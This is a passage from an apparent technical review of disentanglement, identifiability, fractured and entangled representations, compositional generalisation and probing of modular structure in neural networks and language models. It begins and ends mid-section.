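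Pairs in which few factors change are one case of the broader idea that changes in the world are sparse. Related methods compare data from before and after interventions on the hidden variables. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list six assumptions behind the strongest of these results, including that each intervention alters exactly one variable, and note that the six rarely all hold in practice. Under weaker assumptions, they can separate the variables that the interventions affect from the rest, but not from one another.

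*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the observation, without assuming that they are statistically independent. In the simplest version, each factor controls its own set of pixels and can't be split into smaller parts that do the same. If the learned decoder also gives each latent its own set of pixels, the latents recover the factors, up to order and an invertible transformation within each. A factor here can be a whole object with several properties.

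This condition fails when one object casts a shadow on another or partly hides it. A looser version lets the sets of pixels overlap as long as neither contains the other, but it needs further assumptions about the decoder. The simplest version would separate two balls lying side by side, but not the colour and size of one ball, since both affect the same pixels.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, allow several factors to affect the same pixel. A small change in one factor moves the image in some direction in pixel space, and these directions are the columns of the *Jacobian* of the generator, the function that maps factors to images. The researchers assume that these columns are perpendicular at every point, that every combination of factor values can occur, and that a technical condition rules out effects belonging only to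 several factors jointly. Under these assumptions, the data determine the factors up to order and rescaling, even if the factors are correlated.

Their example of a ball on a rectangular field shows why both assumptions are needed. The ball's position can be described by its x and y coordinates or by its distance and angle from the centre. In both descriptions, changing one coordinate moves the ball perpendicular to the direction it moves when the other changes, so the first assumption permits both. But the ball can travel further towards a corner than towards the nearest side, so some combinations of distance and angle never occur. Only x and y therefore satisfy the second assumption. On a round field x and y would fail, because the largest possible x depends on y. The factors this method recovers therefore depend on the range of the data, as the modularity of neurons did in the work of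 Dorrell and colleagues.

Simon and colleagues tested the theory on 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that model a probability distribution. Without a penalty on non-perpendicular effects, the flows matched the data but did not recover the factors. With the penalty, they often recovered the factors almost perfectly, but the data were synthetic and built to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

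A second experiment used the β-VAE, whose encoder adds independent noise to each latent. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this noise pushes the latents towards perpendicular effects. When Simon and colleagues used a more flexible noise model but kept the pressure towards independent latents, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one dataset and from 0.53 to 0.18 on another. The original β-VAE's scores on the second dataset varied widely between seeds, but four other scores also fell. The result supports the explanation by Burgess and colleagues and suggests that the β-VAE's success depended on a noise model that designers had chosen mainly to simplify the calculations.

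The findings of Simon and colleagues are compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they say their findings challenge it. The two are compatible because the theorem concerns arbitrary generators, and Simon and colleagues restrict which generators are allowed.

**Piecewise decoders.** Wu also works without labels. Wu assumes that the latents follow a mixture of several Gaussians, and that no linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, maps this mixture onto itself. This excludes the rotation above. The decoder is assumed to apply a different linear rule in each region of the latent space, as networks built from ReLU units do. Under further conditions on how these regions meet, the data determine the decoder and the latents' distribution up to a single linear map and shift. That map can still mix lightness with size unless the latents are also independent within each Gaussian.

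### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

Two networks can learn the same representation without either finding the true factors. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes agreement between networks from recovery of the factors. A representation is *statistically identifiable* if independent training runs lead to the same result, up to a simple transformation and a small error. It is *structurally identifiable* if the result also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. If a network learned u₁ and u₂ on every run, its representation would be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

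Their main theorem concerns the first property. Suppose every successful run computes the same outputs, and the part of the network after a given layer barely stretches or squeezes distances. Then that layer's representations agree across runs up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error that grows with the amount of distortion. When the researchers reduced this distortion in autoencoders for handwritten digits, the representations from different runs agreed more closely.

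Applying linear ICA after training can remove the remaining rotation. The first step, *whitening*, rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The second step is to find the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible, because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. This leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined. For the coordinates to match the true factors, the factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that generates the data must roughly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly.

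In tests on pretrained models, the recipe removed some of the differences between runs. For two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, it achieved 25% of the improvement of the best possible rotation. For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, it achieved up to 59%. Even the best linear map between the two Pythia models left an average error of 13% of the representation's diameter.

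Nelson and colleagues found that, on four image datasets with known factors, adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised its average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. The β-VAE did better on compactness, which measures whether each factor occupies a single latent. They used labels to choose the best version of each model, so their results don't show how to choose a good model without labels, which is the problem Locatello and colleagues found.

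They also applied the recipe to a large model of cell images, in which differences between laboratory batches can obscure biological effects. For all six genes tested, ICA made it easier to recognise altered cells in new batches, but whitening alone accounted for more than half of each gain. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and its limit on stretching is hard to check in real networks.

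### Large models trained by gradient descent

The impossibility result rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible world, but a particular network may still separate its factors. The architecture, starting weights and optimiser all favour some of the representations that fit the data over others, and these inductive biases are an assumption about the world. In the β-VAE, such a bias can separate factors even though nobody chose it for that purpose. Whether a large model's biases match the structure of its data has to be tested empirically, because a low training loss doesn't establish that they do.

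Some ambiguities do more harm than others. The 45-degree rotation is fairly harmless because it keeps lightness and size along perpendicular directions. The representation is still factored, but someone without labels would not know which directions to look at. If each point is instead rotated about the origin by an angle that grows quickly with the point's distance from the origin, the normal distribution stays the same, but no single direction tracks size any more. The small transformers in the previous section did not scramble the factors in this way, which suggests that their biases suited those toy worlds.

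Language models also learn from more than isolated, unlabelled examples, because each token follows earlier text. Khemakhem and colleagues allow previous data points to serve as the label, so text might supply some of the variation that identifiability requires. However, their theorem is about a different kind of model and does not establish this for language models.

Only a weaker guarantee applies to language models. Nelson and colleagues explain that, in earlier work, language models trained perfectly on unlimited data were shown to learn the same representation in the layer just before the output, up to an unknown linear map. A linear map can change the angle between perpendicular directions, so even this idealised result does not show whether the factors occupy orthogonal subspaces.

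## The view that trained networks are fractured and entangled

If many internal representations fit the same data, training determines which one a network learns. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that it is usually a bad one. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards one fixed objective tend to produce correct outputs from disorganised internal representations. Such training typically uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

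A representation can be disorganised in two ways. It is *fractured* if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, such as separate mechanisms for counting bricks and counting apples. It is *entangled* if things that should vary separately affect each other. For example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour in an image generator might also change the foliage in the background. Either fault can occur alone. A network with two copies of a colour subspace, neither of which affects shape, is fractured but not entangled. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which holds each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate. Kumar and colleagues compare this ideal to clean, modular software, and a fractured representation to spaghetti code full of copied and pasted logic.

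### One skull, two networks

Their main experiment uses networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel draws the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel likewise shows everything that neuron does, a complete view that nobody can get in a language model.

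Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website that let people breed pictures without setting them a target. In each round, a user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated the parents' networks to produce the next 15. Users could publish a picture for others to breed further. The networks started small and gained neurons and connections over the generations.

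One network evolved on Picbreeder draws a skull. The researchers rewrote its irregular wiring as a standard layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks' pictures look identical, but their hidden neurons behave differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons show irregular patchworks, and the left and right halves match only at the output.

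The researchers swept single weights in each network through a range of values and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the trained network, the sweeps produce meaningless distortions. Evolved and trained networks for a butterfly and an apple differ in the same way. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit, while in the trained one, a weight that changes the fruit's size also changes the stem. The researchers chose the displayed sweeps to show both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set.

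Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, so later features were built on a symmetric base. Gradient descent fitted the target pixels from the start. They suggest something similar happens when a language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time. The model needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic in general, so it may develop separate shortcuts for calculus. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which the same family of evolutionary algorithm, given fixed Picbreeder images as targets, produced more bloated networks than the originals. The fixed target may therefore matter more than gradient descent.

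### Why new learning would have side effects

Further training, like a sweep, moves the weights away from a working solution. For example, one network might store the brightness of both eyes in a single weight *a* and that of the background in *c*. A second might use *p* for the left eye, *q* for the right eye and *c* + *p* − *q* for the background. If *a* = *p* = *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, both networks draw the same picture. Gradient descent then trains each network to raise the left eye's brightness to 0.7, using data that cover only that eye.

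| | Left eye | Right eye | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First network after | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Second network after | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the second network, the change spreads too little because the eyes are fractured, and too much because the left eye is entangled with the background. Kumar and colleagues give an example of fracture. If a model does arithmetic separately for calculus and physics, a better method learned in calculus will not carry over to physics. Training on the whole picture would correct both errors, but fine-tuning data rarely cover everything a model can do. If large models are built like the second network, a change of concepts could miss some of the behaviour it should affect and also disturb unrelated behaviour.

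Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that training for predictive fit alone systematically leads to fractured, entangled representations, because it does little to make a network keep mechanisms separate. Thomas reports no experiments, and points out that existing causal models built from neural networks have no standard measure of how far an edit spreads.

### Rewarding regular activations

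Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get better representations out of gradient descent by changing what it rewards. Their *unified factored organizer*, or UFO, is an autoencoder that trains alongside the main network and has to reconstruct that network's activations through a narrow bottleneck. The main network then minimises

task loss + λ × reconstruction error

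where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. The researchers rescale the activations first, so the network cannot lower the error just by making them smaller. They also update the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones, and the pressure on the main network to change them would fade.

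One version compresses each neuron's activations across all inputs, and another compresses a whole layer's activations for one input. In successful runs on the Picbreeder butterfly, both versions produced more symmetric neurons than ordinary training did. But the results varied with the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

The neuron-by-neuron version also produced many redundant neurons. This is predictable because the method's bottleneck has only two dimensions, and neurons with similar patterns are easy to compress together. A smooth pattern that mixes two factors can also compress well. The penalty therefore rewards regularity, but a network can be regular and still duplicate a concept or mix separate ones.

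A second experiment measured the effect on learning. A small transformer learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. One divided by two is 49, for example, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems, and the network trained on half of them. On this task, networks often show *grokking*, which means they generalise long after fitting their training data. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, is known to speed up grokking. Sheppard and colleagues counted the training steps the network needed to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. The table gives results for their fastest version, which compresses individual attention weights (how strongly one position in the sequence draws on another).

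| Training method | Median steps | Runs that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and UFO | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and UFO updated on all activations | 38,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and a fixed, random autoencoder | not reached | 1 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| UFO alone | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

With weight decay, the UFO cut the number of steps by a factor of about 12, and the controls show that both training the autoencoder and updating it selectively mattered. In the version that compresses a whole layer's attention, even a fixed random autoencoder cut the median to 33,000 steps, compared with 13,000 for the full method, so some of the full method's gain came from the bottleneck alone. Each step takes more computation with a UFO, so the saving in computing time is smaller than the saving in steps.

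The speed-up is good evidence that regular representations help a network find a general rule. It is weaker evidence about factoring, because the task has only one rule to learn and no independent concepts to separate.

### How much the pictures prove

A single picture is a poor test of whether training finds factors. The skull's mouth appears at only one width, and nothing in the data shows that it could change while the eyes stay the same, so the trained network had no evidence from which to learn mouth width as a factor. In the experiments by Shai and colleagues, where the factors did vary, small transformers showed a bias towards separating them. Symmetry is a fairer test because the picture does contain it, and the trained network failed that test.

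Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the two halves, but they did not try it. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. One network had to draw three different images, and the orderly structure they had obtained with single images disappeared. But the three images were unrelated and had little in common for a network to reuse, so it is still an open question whether training on many skulls would unify the halves. Kumar and colleagues also argue that more data cannot be the whole answer, because data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge.

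Human selection also gave the evolved networks an advantage. Picbreeder's users saw how random changes to the weights altered a picture and bred from the results they liked. Over many generations, this favours networks that still produce a coherent picture when a weight changes, which is almost exactly what the weight sweeps test. Gradient descent involved no such selection. The comparison shows that an orderly solution exists and that ordinary training did not find it, but not that any automatic method would have.

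Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder with vision-language models instead of human users. The models' collections looked less diverse and less refined than the human one, and the models took smaller steps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the models reached a similar car through a car seat and a dashboard. This supports the idea that people followed an unusual path, but Earle and colleagues did not examine the networks' internal representations.

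Some of the advantage may come from the evolved wiring. When Do and colleagues kept an evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained its other weights from random values, gradient descent produced partly symmetric neurons. They also found that pruning near-duplicate neurons from an ordinary trained network made the remaining neurons more orderly, while other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not.

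The evidence rests on judging pictures by eye, which is the hardest objection to answer. Neurons that look messy can still carry factors in separate subspaces, because factors can be orthogonal without each having its own neurons. Kumar and colleagues tried to rule this out by re-plotting the trained skull network's activations along their principal components. The patterns looked slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved network's. They also swept weights along random directions, which again distorted the trained network's skull but changed the evolved network's skull in meaningful ways. These results are good evidence that the two networks differ, but weaker evidence that the trained network has no clean factors, because a random direction mixes all the directions in a layer and could easily miss a few clean ones.

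Do and colleagues replaced human judgement with a score. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the object. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple, while the best version of their own method scored 0.18, 0.28 and 0.24. The score makes comparisons repeatable, but it measures robustness more than factoring. A weight that changes an apple's size and colour together would pass as long as the result still looked like an apple.

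### What a test in a language model would have to show

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd patterns of failure. Asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 answered correctly in all three trials. Asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Neither result reveals the mechanism. GPT-3 may have had one adding mechanism that received garbled numbers from sentences about animals, and GPT-4 may have several mechanisms that all work.

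Sheppard and colleagues describe the later evidence as mixed. Language models represent counts, colours and days of the week in smooth, regular arrangements, but GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% when researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning. They suggest that representations may be unified for topics with plenty of training data and fractured for topics with little, and they call for better measures of fracture.

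To test for fracture, researchers would have to locate the components that add pencils and those that add chickens, then disable each set in turn. If disabling each set disrupted only one kind of sum, while the model still read the numbers correctly, the model would have two mechanisms for one concept. Evidence that single neurons are mostly understandable would not show whether the model is fractured, because two understandable neurons can do the same job in different contexts.

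To test for entanglement, researchers would change the activations that carry the sum and check whether this affects unrelated outputs more than an equally large change elsewhere does. They would first need to look for the coordinates that best separate the concepts, or they might mistake a rotated but factored representation for an entangled one. Both tests would also need a reference model with a known structure, such as a small one built to add with a single mechanism, to show that the measure can recognise a unified representation.

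The hypothesis is also about learning, so testing it requires fine-tuning a model. Researchers could measure fracture and entanglement first, then teach the model a new rule in one context and check where the rule carries over and what else changes. The results would support the hypothesis only if the internal measurements predicted these effects better than the model's prior accuracy on each concept and the amount of training data about it did.

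## Whether recombining familiar concepts requires factored representations

*Compositional generalisation* is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, someone who has seen red balls, red cubes and blue cubes will recognise a blue ball at first sight. A factored representation, which here would keep colour and shape apart, makes new combinations easy to recognise but isn't enough for drawing them. A network can also pass many tests of recombination without factoring, so success on these tests is not necessarily evidence for factored representations or against the fractured ones that Kumar and colleagues expect.

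### From Fodor and Pylyshyn to SCAN

According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks are structurally unable to build complex representations out of simpler ones. They considered recombining familiar parts a hallmark of human intelligence.

Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made the question measurable with SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. A person who knows "jump twice" and "turn" understands "turn twice" without being taught it, and SCAN tests whether a network does too. Their paper, *Generalization without Systematicity*, reported that the recurrent networks they tested handled some new commands but did not reliably recombine words. T5, an early large language model, later did much better on tests of this kind after fine-tuning, but its score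 was still not perfect.

### Drawing a missing combination

If networks recombine badly because they mix concepts, disentangled networks should do better. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing some combinations from two sets of simple images, training models on the rest and testing whether they could reconstruct the missing ones. The models were ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, which reached very different degrees of disentanglement. For an easy test, they removed one of 243 groups of images, which contained small ellipses in one corner within a certain range of angles. For a harder test, they removed every image with a square in the right half, about a sixth of the total. The models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

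Every model passed the easy test and failed the hard one, however disentangled it was. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while disentangled ones drew a similar shape that had appeared there in training. Even a decoder given the true factor values could not draw the missing squares. Another model was trained to copy a chosen property from one image to another, which requires combining factors. It learned highly disentangled representations, but in the hard test its error (negative log-likelihood) rose from 50 on training images to 346 on the missing combinations. Montero and colleagues conclude that all these models interpolate between similar training images, which works only when few combinations are missing.

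In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) found results more favourable to disentanglement. They trained over 2,000 models with 17 approaches and tested whether the models could infer the factor values in an image. None of the approaches solved the problem, but more disentangled models did better, with a correlation of 0.63. A readout trained on a perfectly disentangled representation generalised almost without error (an R² of at least 0.99).

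The disagreement may arise because the two tasks make different demands. To name a shape, a readout can ignore its position. To draw a square on the right, a decoder must determine which pixels the square covers, which depends on shape and position together. Even a perfectly factored input does not contain the rule for combining them. Later work by Montero's group fits this explanation. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) examines why highly disentangled models still fail on harder combinations. According to the summary in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), the failure appears when factors interact.

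Other explanations are still possible. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) points out that the negative results came from VAEs that represent each factor with a single number, and argues for using a vector instead. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes newer studies in which networks with compositional representations failed because they memorised examples or took shortcuts.

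### The linear factorisation theorem

These experiments tested whether disentangled models generalise. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) instead ask what a model's representation must look like if the model generalises. They study encoders such as CLIP, which turn an image into a vector called an *embedding*. Linear classifiers then detect each concept from the embedding. CLIP's text encoder can supply these classifiers. For example, its vector for "a photo of a cat" provides the weights for recognising cats.

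Uselis and colleagues set three requirements. *Divisibility* means that, for every combination of concept values, the embedding space has a region where the classifiers predict that combination. *Transferability* means that classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations are correct on all combinations. *Stability* means that classifiers trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities as each other on every input.

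The theorem covers *k* concepts with two values each, and two ways of choosing the permitted subsets. One permits any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other permits sets of *k* + 1, consisting of one anchor combination and the *k* combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. If all three requirements hold under either choice, every embedding is a sum with one vector per concept:

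z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

where uᵢ depends only on the value of concept *i*. Changing one concept therefore always shifts the embedding by the same vector, and the shifts for different concepts are perpendicular.

For shape and colour, both choices allow any three of the four combinations. The table gives three possible sets of two-dimensional embeddings.

| Layout | Red ball | Red cube | Blue ball | Blue cube |
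|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Slanted | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 2) | (7, 2) |
| Stretched | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 3) |

Gradient descent on the usual classification loss tends towards the *max-margin* boundary, which lies midway between the two classes where they are closest. In the factored layout, any three objects give the same boundaries, a vertical line at 2 for shape and a horizontal line at 1 for colour, so the fourth object always falls on the correct side of both.

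The slanted layout is also additive, because turning red into blue always adds (3, 2). But this shift isn't perpendicular to the shape shift of (4, 0). If the blue ball is missing from training, the shape boundary is again the vertical line at 2, and the blue ball falls on the cubes' side of it. The colour classifier gets it wrong too, so the blue ball is classified as a red cube. Linear classifiers that get all four objects right exist, but training on those three objects doesn't produce them.

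In the stretched layout, turning red into blue adds (0, 2) to a ball and (0, 3) to a cube, so the embedding is not additive. Yet training on any three objects still gives the correct answer for the fourth. Only stability fails, because the colour boundary is at a height of 1 when the blue cube is missing and 1.5 when the blue ball is missing. Correct recombination alone therefore doesn't require a network to factor exactly.

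### Why stability forces the factors apart

The proof scales each classifier so that the training points nearest the boundary score +1 on one side and −1 on the other. If the blue cube is left out of training, the red cube is the only cube, so it is the cube nearest the boundary and scores exactly +1 for shape. Each of the other objects is likewise the only example of its shape when its counterpart in the other colour is left out. Stability requires the classifier to be the same whichever object is left out, so every cube scores +1 and every ball −1, whatever its colour. By the same reasoning, every red object scores −1 for colour and every blue object +1.

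The max-margin weights point along the shortest step from the lone object to the opposite class, where a class includes all the points between its members. When the red cube is the lone cube, this step might end at the red ball or somewhere between the two balls, but it can't lower the colour score, because red already has the lowest. When the red ball is the lone ball, the shortest step to the cubes can't lower the colour score either. Stability makes these two steps exact opposites, so neither can change the colour score. The step from the red cube must therefore end at the red ball. By the same argument, the same vector leads from the blue cube to the blue ball, which makes the embedding additive. Changing an object's colour doesn't change its shape score, so the colour shift is perpendicular to the shape weights and hence to the shape shift.

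The converse also holds for two-valued concepts, so an additive embedding with perpendicular shifts guarantees transferability and stability. Changing an object's shape moves its embedding by the shape shift, and changing its colour as well adds a perpendicular move, which increases the distance. The closest ball and cube therefore differ only in shape, and one such pair is enough to place the shape boundary correctly. Any set with more than half of the combinations contains such a pair for every concept. With ten concepts, the anchor design needs only 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

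### The minimum number of dimensions

Uselis and colleagues also prove that the embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. A linear classifier for a two-valued concept divides the embedding space with one flat boundary. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few. The same counting argument works for any number of concepts. The bound assumes only that linear classifiers read every combination correctly, so it also holds for entangled embeddings.

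Giving a concept more values does not raise the minimum number of dimensions. Four colours can sit at positions 1 to 4 on a single line. If the classifier for colour *j* multiplies the position by 2*j* and subtracts *j*², an object at position 3 gets scores of 5, 8, 9 and 8, so the third colour scores highest. One object's shape, colour and size therefore fit in three dimensions, whereas a network needs nine to track separate probabilities for all their values. If each classifier must instead give one fixed score for a match and another for every mismatch, the minimum for *k* concepts with *n* values each rises to 1 + *k*(*n* − 1).

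### Evidence from vision encoders

Uselis and colleagues tested how closely real models match this structure, using encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. The three main datasets show simple coloured shapes, a robot arm with various objects, and rendered animals against different backgrounds. For each concept value, such as "small", they averaged the embeddings of all images with that value. They then checked how well a sum of these averages reproduced each embedding.

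The sums explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. The researchers first restricted the embeddings to the directions that the classifiers use and gave those directions equal variance, because otherwise one dominant concept can inflate the score. A middling score is still hard to interpret, because in one of the paper's illustrations, an embedding with no information about one of its two concepts scores 0.56 after this correction. The unexplained part of the real embeddings was spread over many directions, so a few missing interactions between concepts wouldn't account for it.

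The shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, ignoring sign (an angle of about 84 degrees), compared with 0.32 (about 71 degrees) in an untrained encoder. Training brings the concepts closer to right angles, though two random directions in 768 dimensions would average only about 0.03. Shifts within a concept were much more similar, at around 0.54, because values such as sizes and positions tend to lie along one or two directions. The contrast was weaker on another set of images, each labelled with an adjective and a noun. In one CLIP model, similarity averaged 0.10 among nouns, 0.14 among adjectives and 0.07 between the two groups.

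In the survey, encoders with more additive embeddings also recognised concepts in unseen combinations more accurately. This held on all three datasets when the researchers trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. The relationship persisted when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where most encoders were already close to perfect.

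This is a correlation across finished models, and a better encoder might have both more additive embeddings and higher accuracy for some other reason. One of the paper's experiments suggests such a reason, because it shows that ordinary classification can produce much of the additive structure by itself. The researchers optimised embeddings directly with standard classification losses, using every combination when there were 100,000 or fewer. The set-up did not reward generalisation, but in most cases the sums still explained at least 0.7 of the variance, and the angles between concepts came closer to 90 degrees as the number of concepts grew. To separate the two explanations, researchers could make an encoder's embeddings less additive without removing any information, and check whether accuracy on new combinations falls.

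### What the theorem leaves open

Exact stability is the most demanding assumption. Real classifiers trained on different data never agree perfectly, and the theorem doesn't bound how far an embedding can depart from the factored form when they agree only roughly. Without stability, the departure can be large. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings on which linear classifiers are perfectly accurate, although a sum of concept vectors explains only 0.32 of the embeddings' variance. They suggest that future work replace exact stability with an approximate version.

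The proof also holds the encoder fixed and retrains only the classifiers. The "unseen" combinations are new to the classifiers, but the encoder may have been trained on them. A network that learns from scratch has to map an unfamiliar blue ball to a sensible position in its representation space before any classifier can read it, and the theorem assumes the encoder already does this.

The theorem's conclusion applies only to the layer that feeds the linear classifiers. If a model has a more complex readout, everything before the final linear step counts as part of the encoder, so concepts could still be thoroughly mixed in earlier layers. The proof also covers only two-valued concepts. For concepts with more values, an additive embedding still allows correct classifiers, but ordinary training may not find them.

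Some combinations also depend on relations, which a list of concepts leaves out. A picture of a cat on a person contains the same concepts as a picture of a person on a cat. An embedding that only adds the vectors for red, ball, blue and cube is the same for a red ball beside a blue cube as for a blue ball beside a red cube. To tell such scenes apart, a network has to record which properties belong to which object. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* does this by tying each value, such as yellow, to a role, such as colour. Given "yellow" and "colour", its mechanism retrieves the matching object and can then look up its shape.

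Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, also let concepts interact in complex ways rather than requiring them to simply add. They argue that generalisation depends on breaking high-level concepts into simpler ones that can be transferred between similar contexts. For example, someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can picture it by analogy with a chicken eating rice. Because the theory allows complex interactions, it supports decomposition but not the more specific claim that shifts are perpendicular.

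### Recombination in language models

The theorem concerns encoders that turn one input into one embedding, so it doesn't directly apply to language models, whose representation of a word depends on the words before it. The closest counterpart in language is the *homomorphism error* from *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), which is lower when the representation of a phrase follows more closely from the representations of its parts. In small transformers trained on tasks like SCAN, a low error distinguished models that had learned compositional structure from those that relied on memorised examples or spurious correlations. The paper also reports that the measure can help improve generalisation, which is stronger evidence than the survey's correlation, though only for small models.

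A model can have a low homomorphism error without additive representations. For instance, "twice" could rotate the vectors for "jump" and "turn" in the same way, which would give the model a reusable rule without adding a separate component for "twice". Pretrained language models also depart from the theorem's geometry. For example, the language and topic timers that Zhang and Marin-Llobet found were separable but not orthogonal.

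Much of the remaining evidence on larger models is only about behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading language models failed tests of compositional generalisation, and examines whether rewarding a model for a completely correct answer works better than correcting it token by token. Neither a failure nor an improvement on such tests would show how the model stores its concepts.

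The clearest successes without disentanglement come from smaller networks. Montero and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Chaabouni and colleagues in which networks communicating in invented languages could handle new combinations with or without entangled representations, as long as the training set was rich enough. An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion, finding that recurrent networks recalling lists of words succeeded only after developing highly selective units. Large language models train on far richer data than the networks in either study, so many combinations that look new may closely resemble training examples. Their success at recombination is therefore weak evidence of factoring unless researchers control which combinations appeared in training.

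## What probing shows about modular structure in large language models

Large language models train on text whose factors nobody chose or listed. To find out what a model represents or computes separately, researchers read its activations, change them, or switch off some of its components. A model has separable *content* if researchers can read or change one property in the activations without disturbing others. It has separable *computation* if they can disable the components that do one job and leave other jobs intact. Neither kind of separability guarantees the other. For example, a model could store colour and size along perpendicular directions but compute both with the same components.

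### What a successful probe proves

If a linear probe reads colour accurately, some weighted sum of the activations tracks colour, but colour may not have a subspace of its own. In the toy world of shapes, colours and sizes, a joint representation stores a probability for each of the sixty kinds of object. Fifteen are red, and adding their probabilities gives the exact probability of red. A linear probe can do this addition, so it works as well on a fully joint representation as on a factored one. Shai and colleagues distinguished the two in small transformers by counting dimensions and varying one factor at a time. Researchers can rarely run either test on ordinary text, because nobody has a full list of its factors and changing one property of a sentence usually changes others.

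The model may also not use what a probe reads, as seems true of the belief states that Dai and colleagues read in OLMo-2-1B. Even when removing a direction has an effect, the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the best place to disrupt it. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, tested this on 17 concepts, including negation and deception. The paper compared removal at the layer where a concept separates most clearly from its opposite with removal slightly later, where the concept's direction stops turning from layer to layer. The later removal disrupted the concept more in 304 of 442 model-concept pairs, though in only 44% of pairs for the Gemma models. In GPT-2-XL, removing negation at its clearest layer left 59% of the original separation, while removing it one layer later left 31%. Both GPT-2-XL figures measure separation inside the model, so they don't show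 how much the output changed.

A probe's accuracy also applies only to the kind of text and the model version researchers tested it on. Concept directions can flip during a long conversation, and further training can move them.

### Three features in two dimensions

A model may need to represent more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks do this by storing features along directions that are not perpendicular, even though this causes some interference between them.

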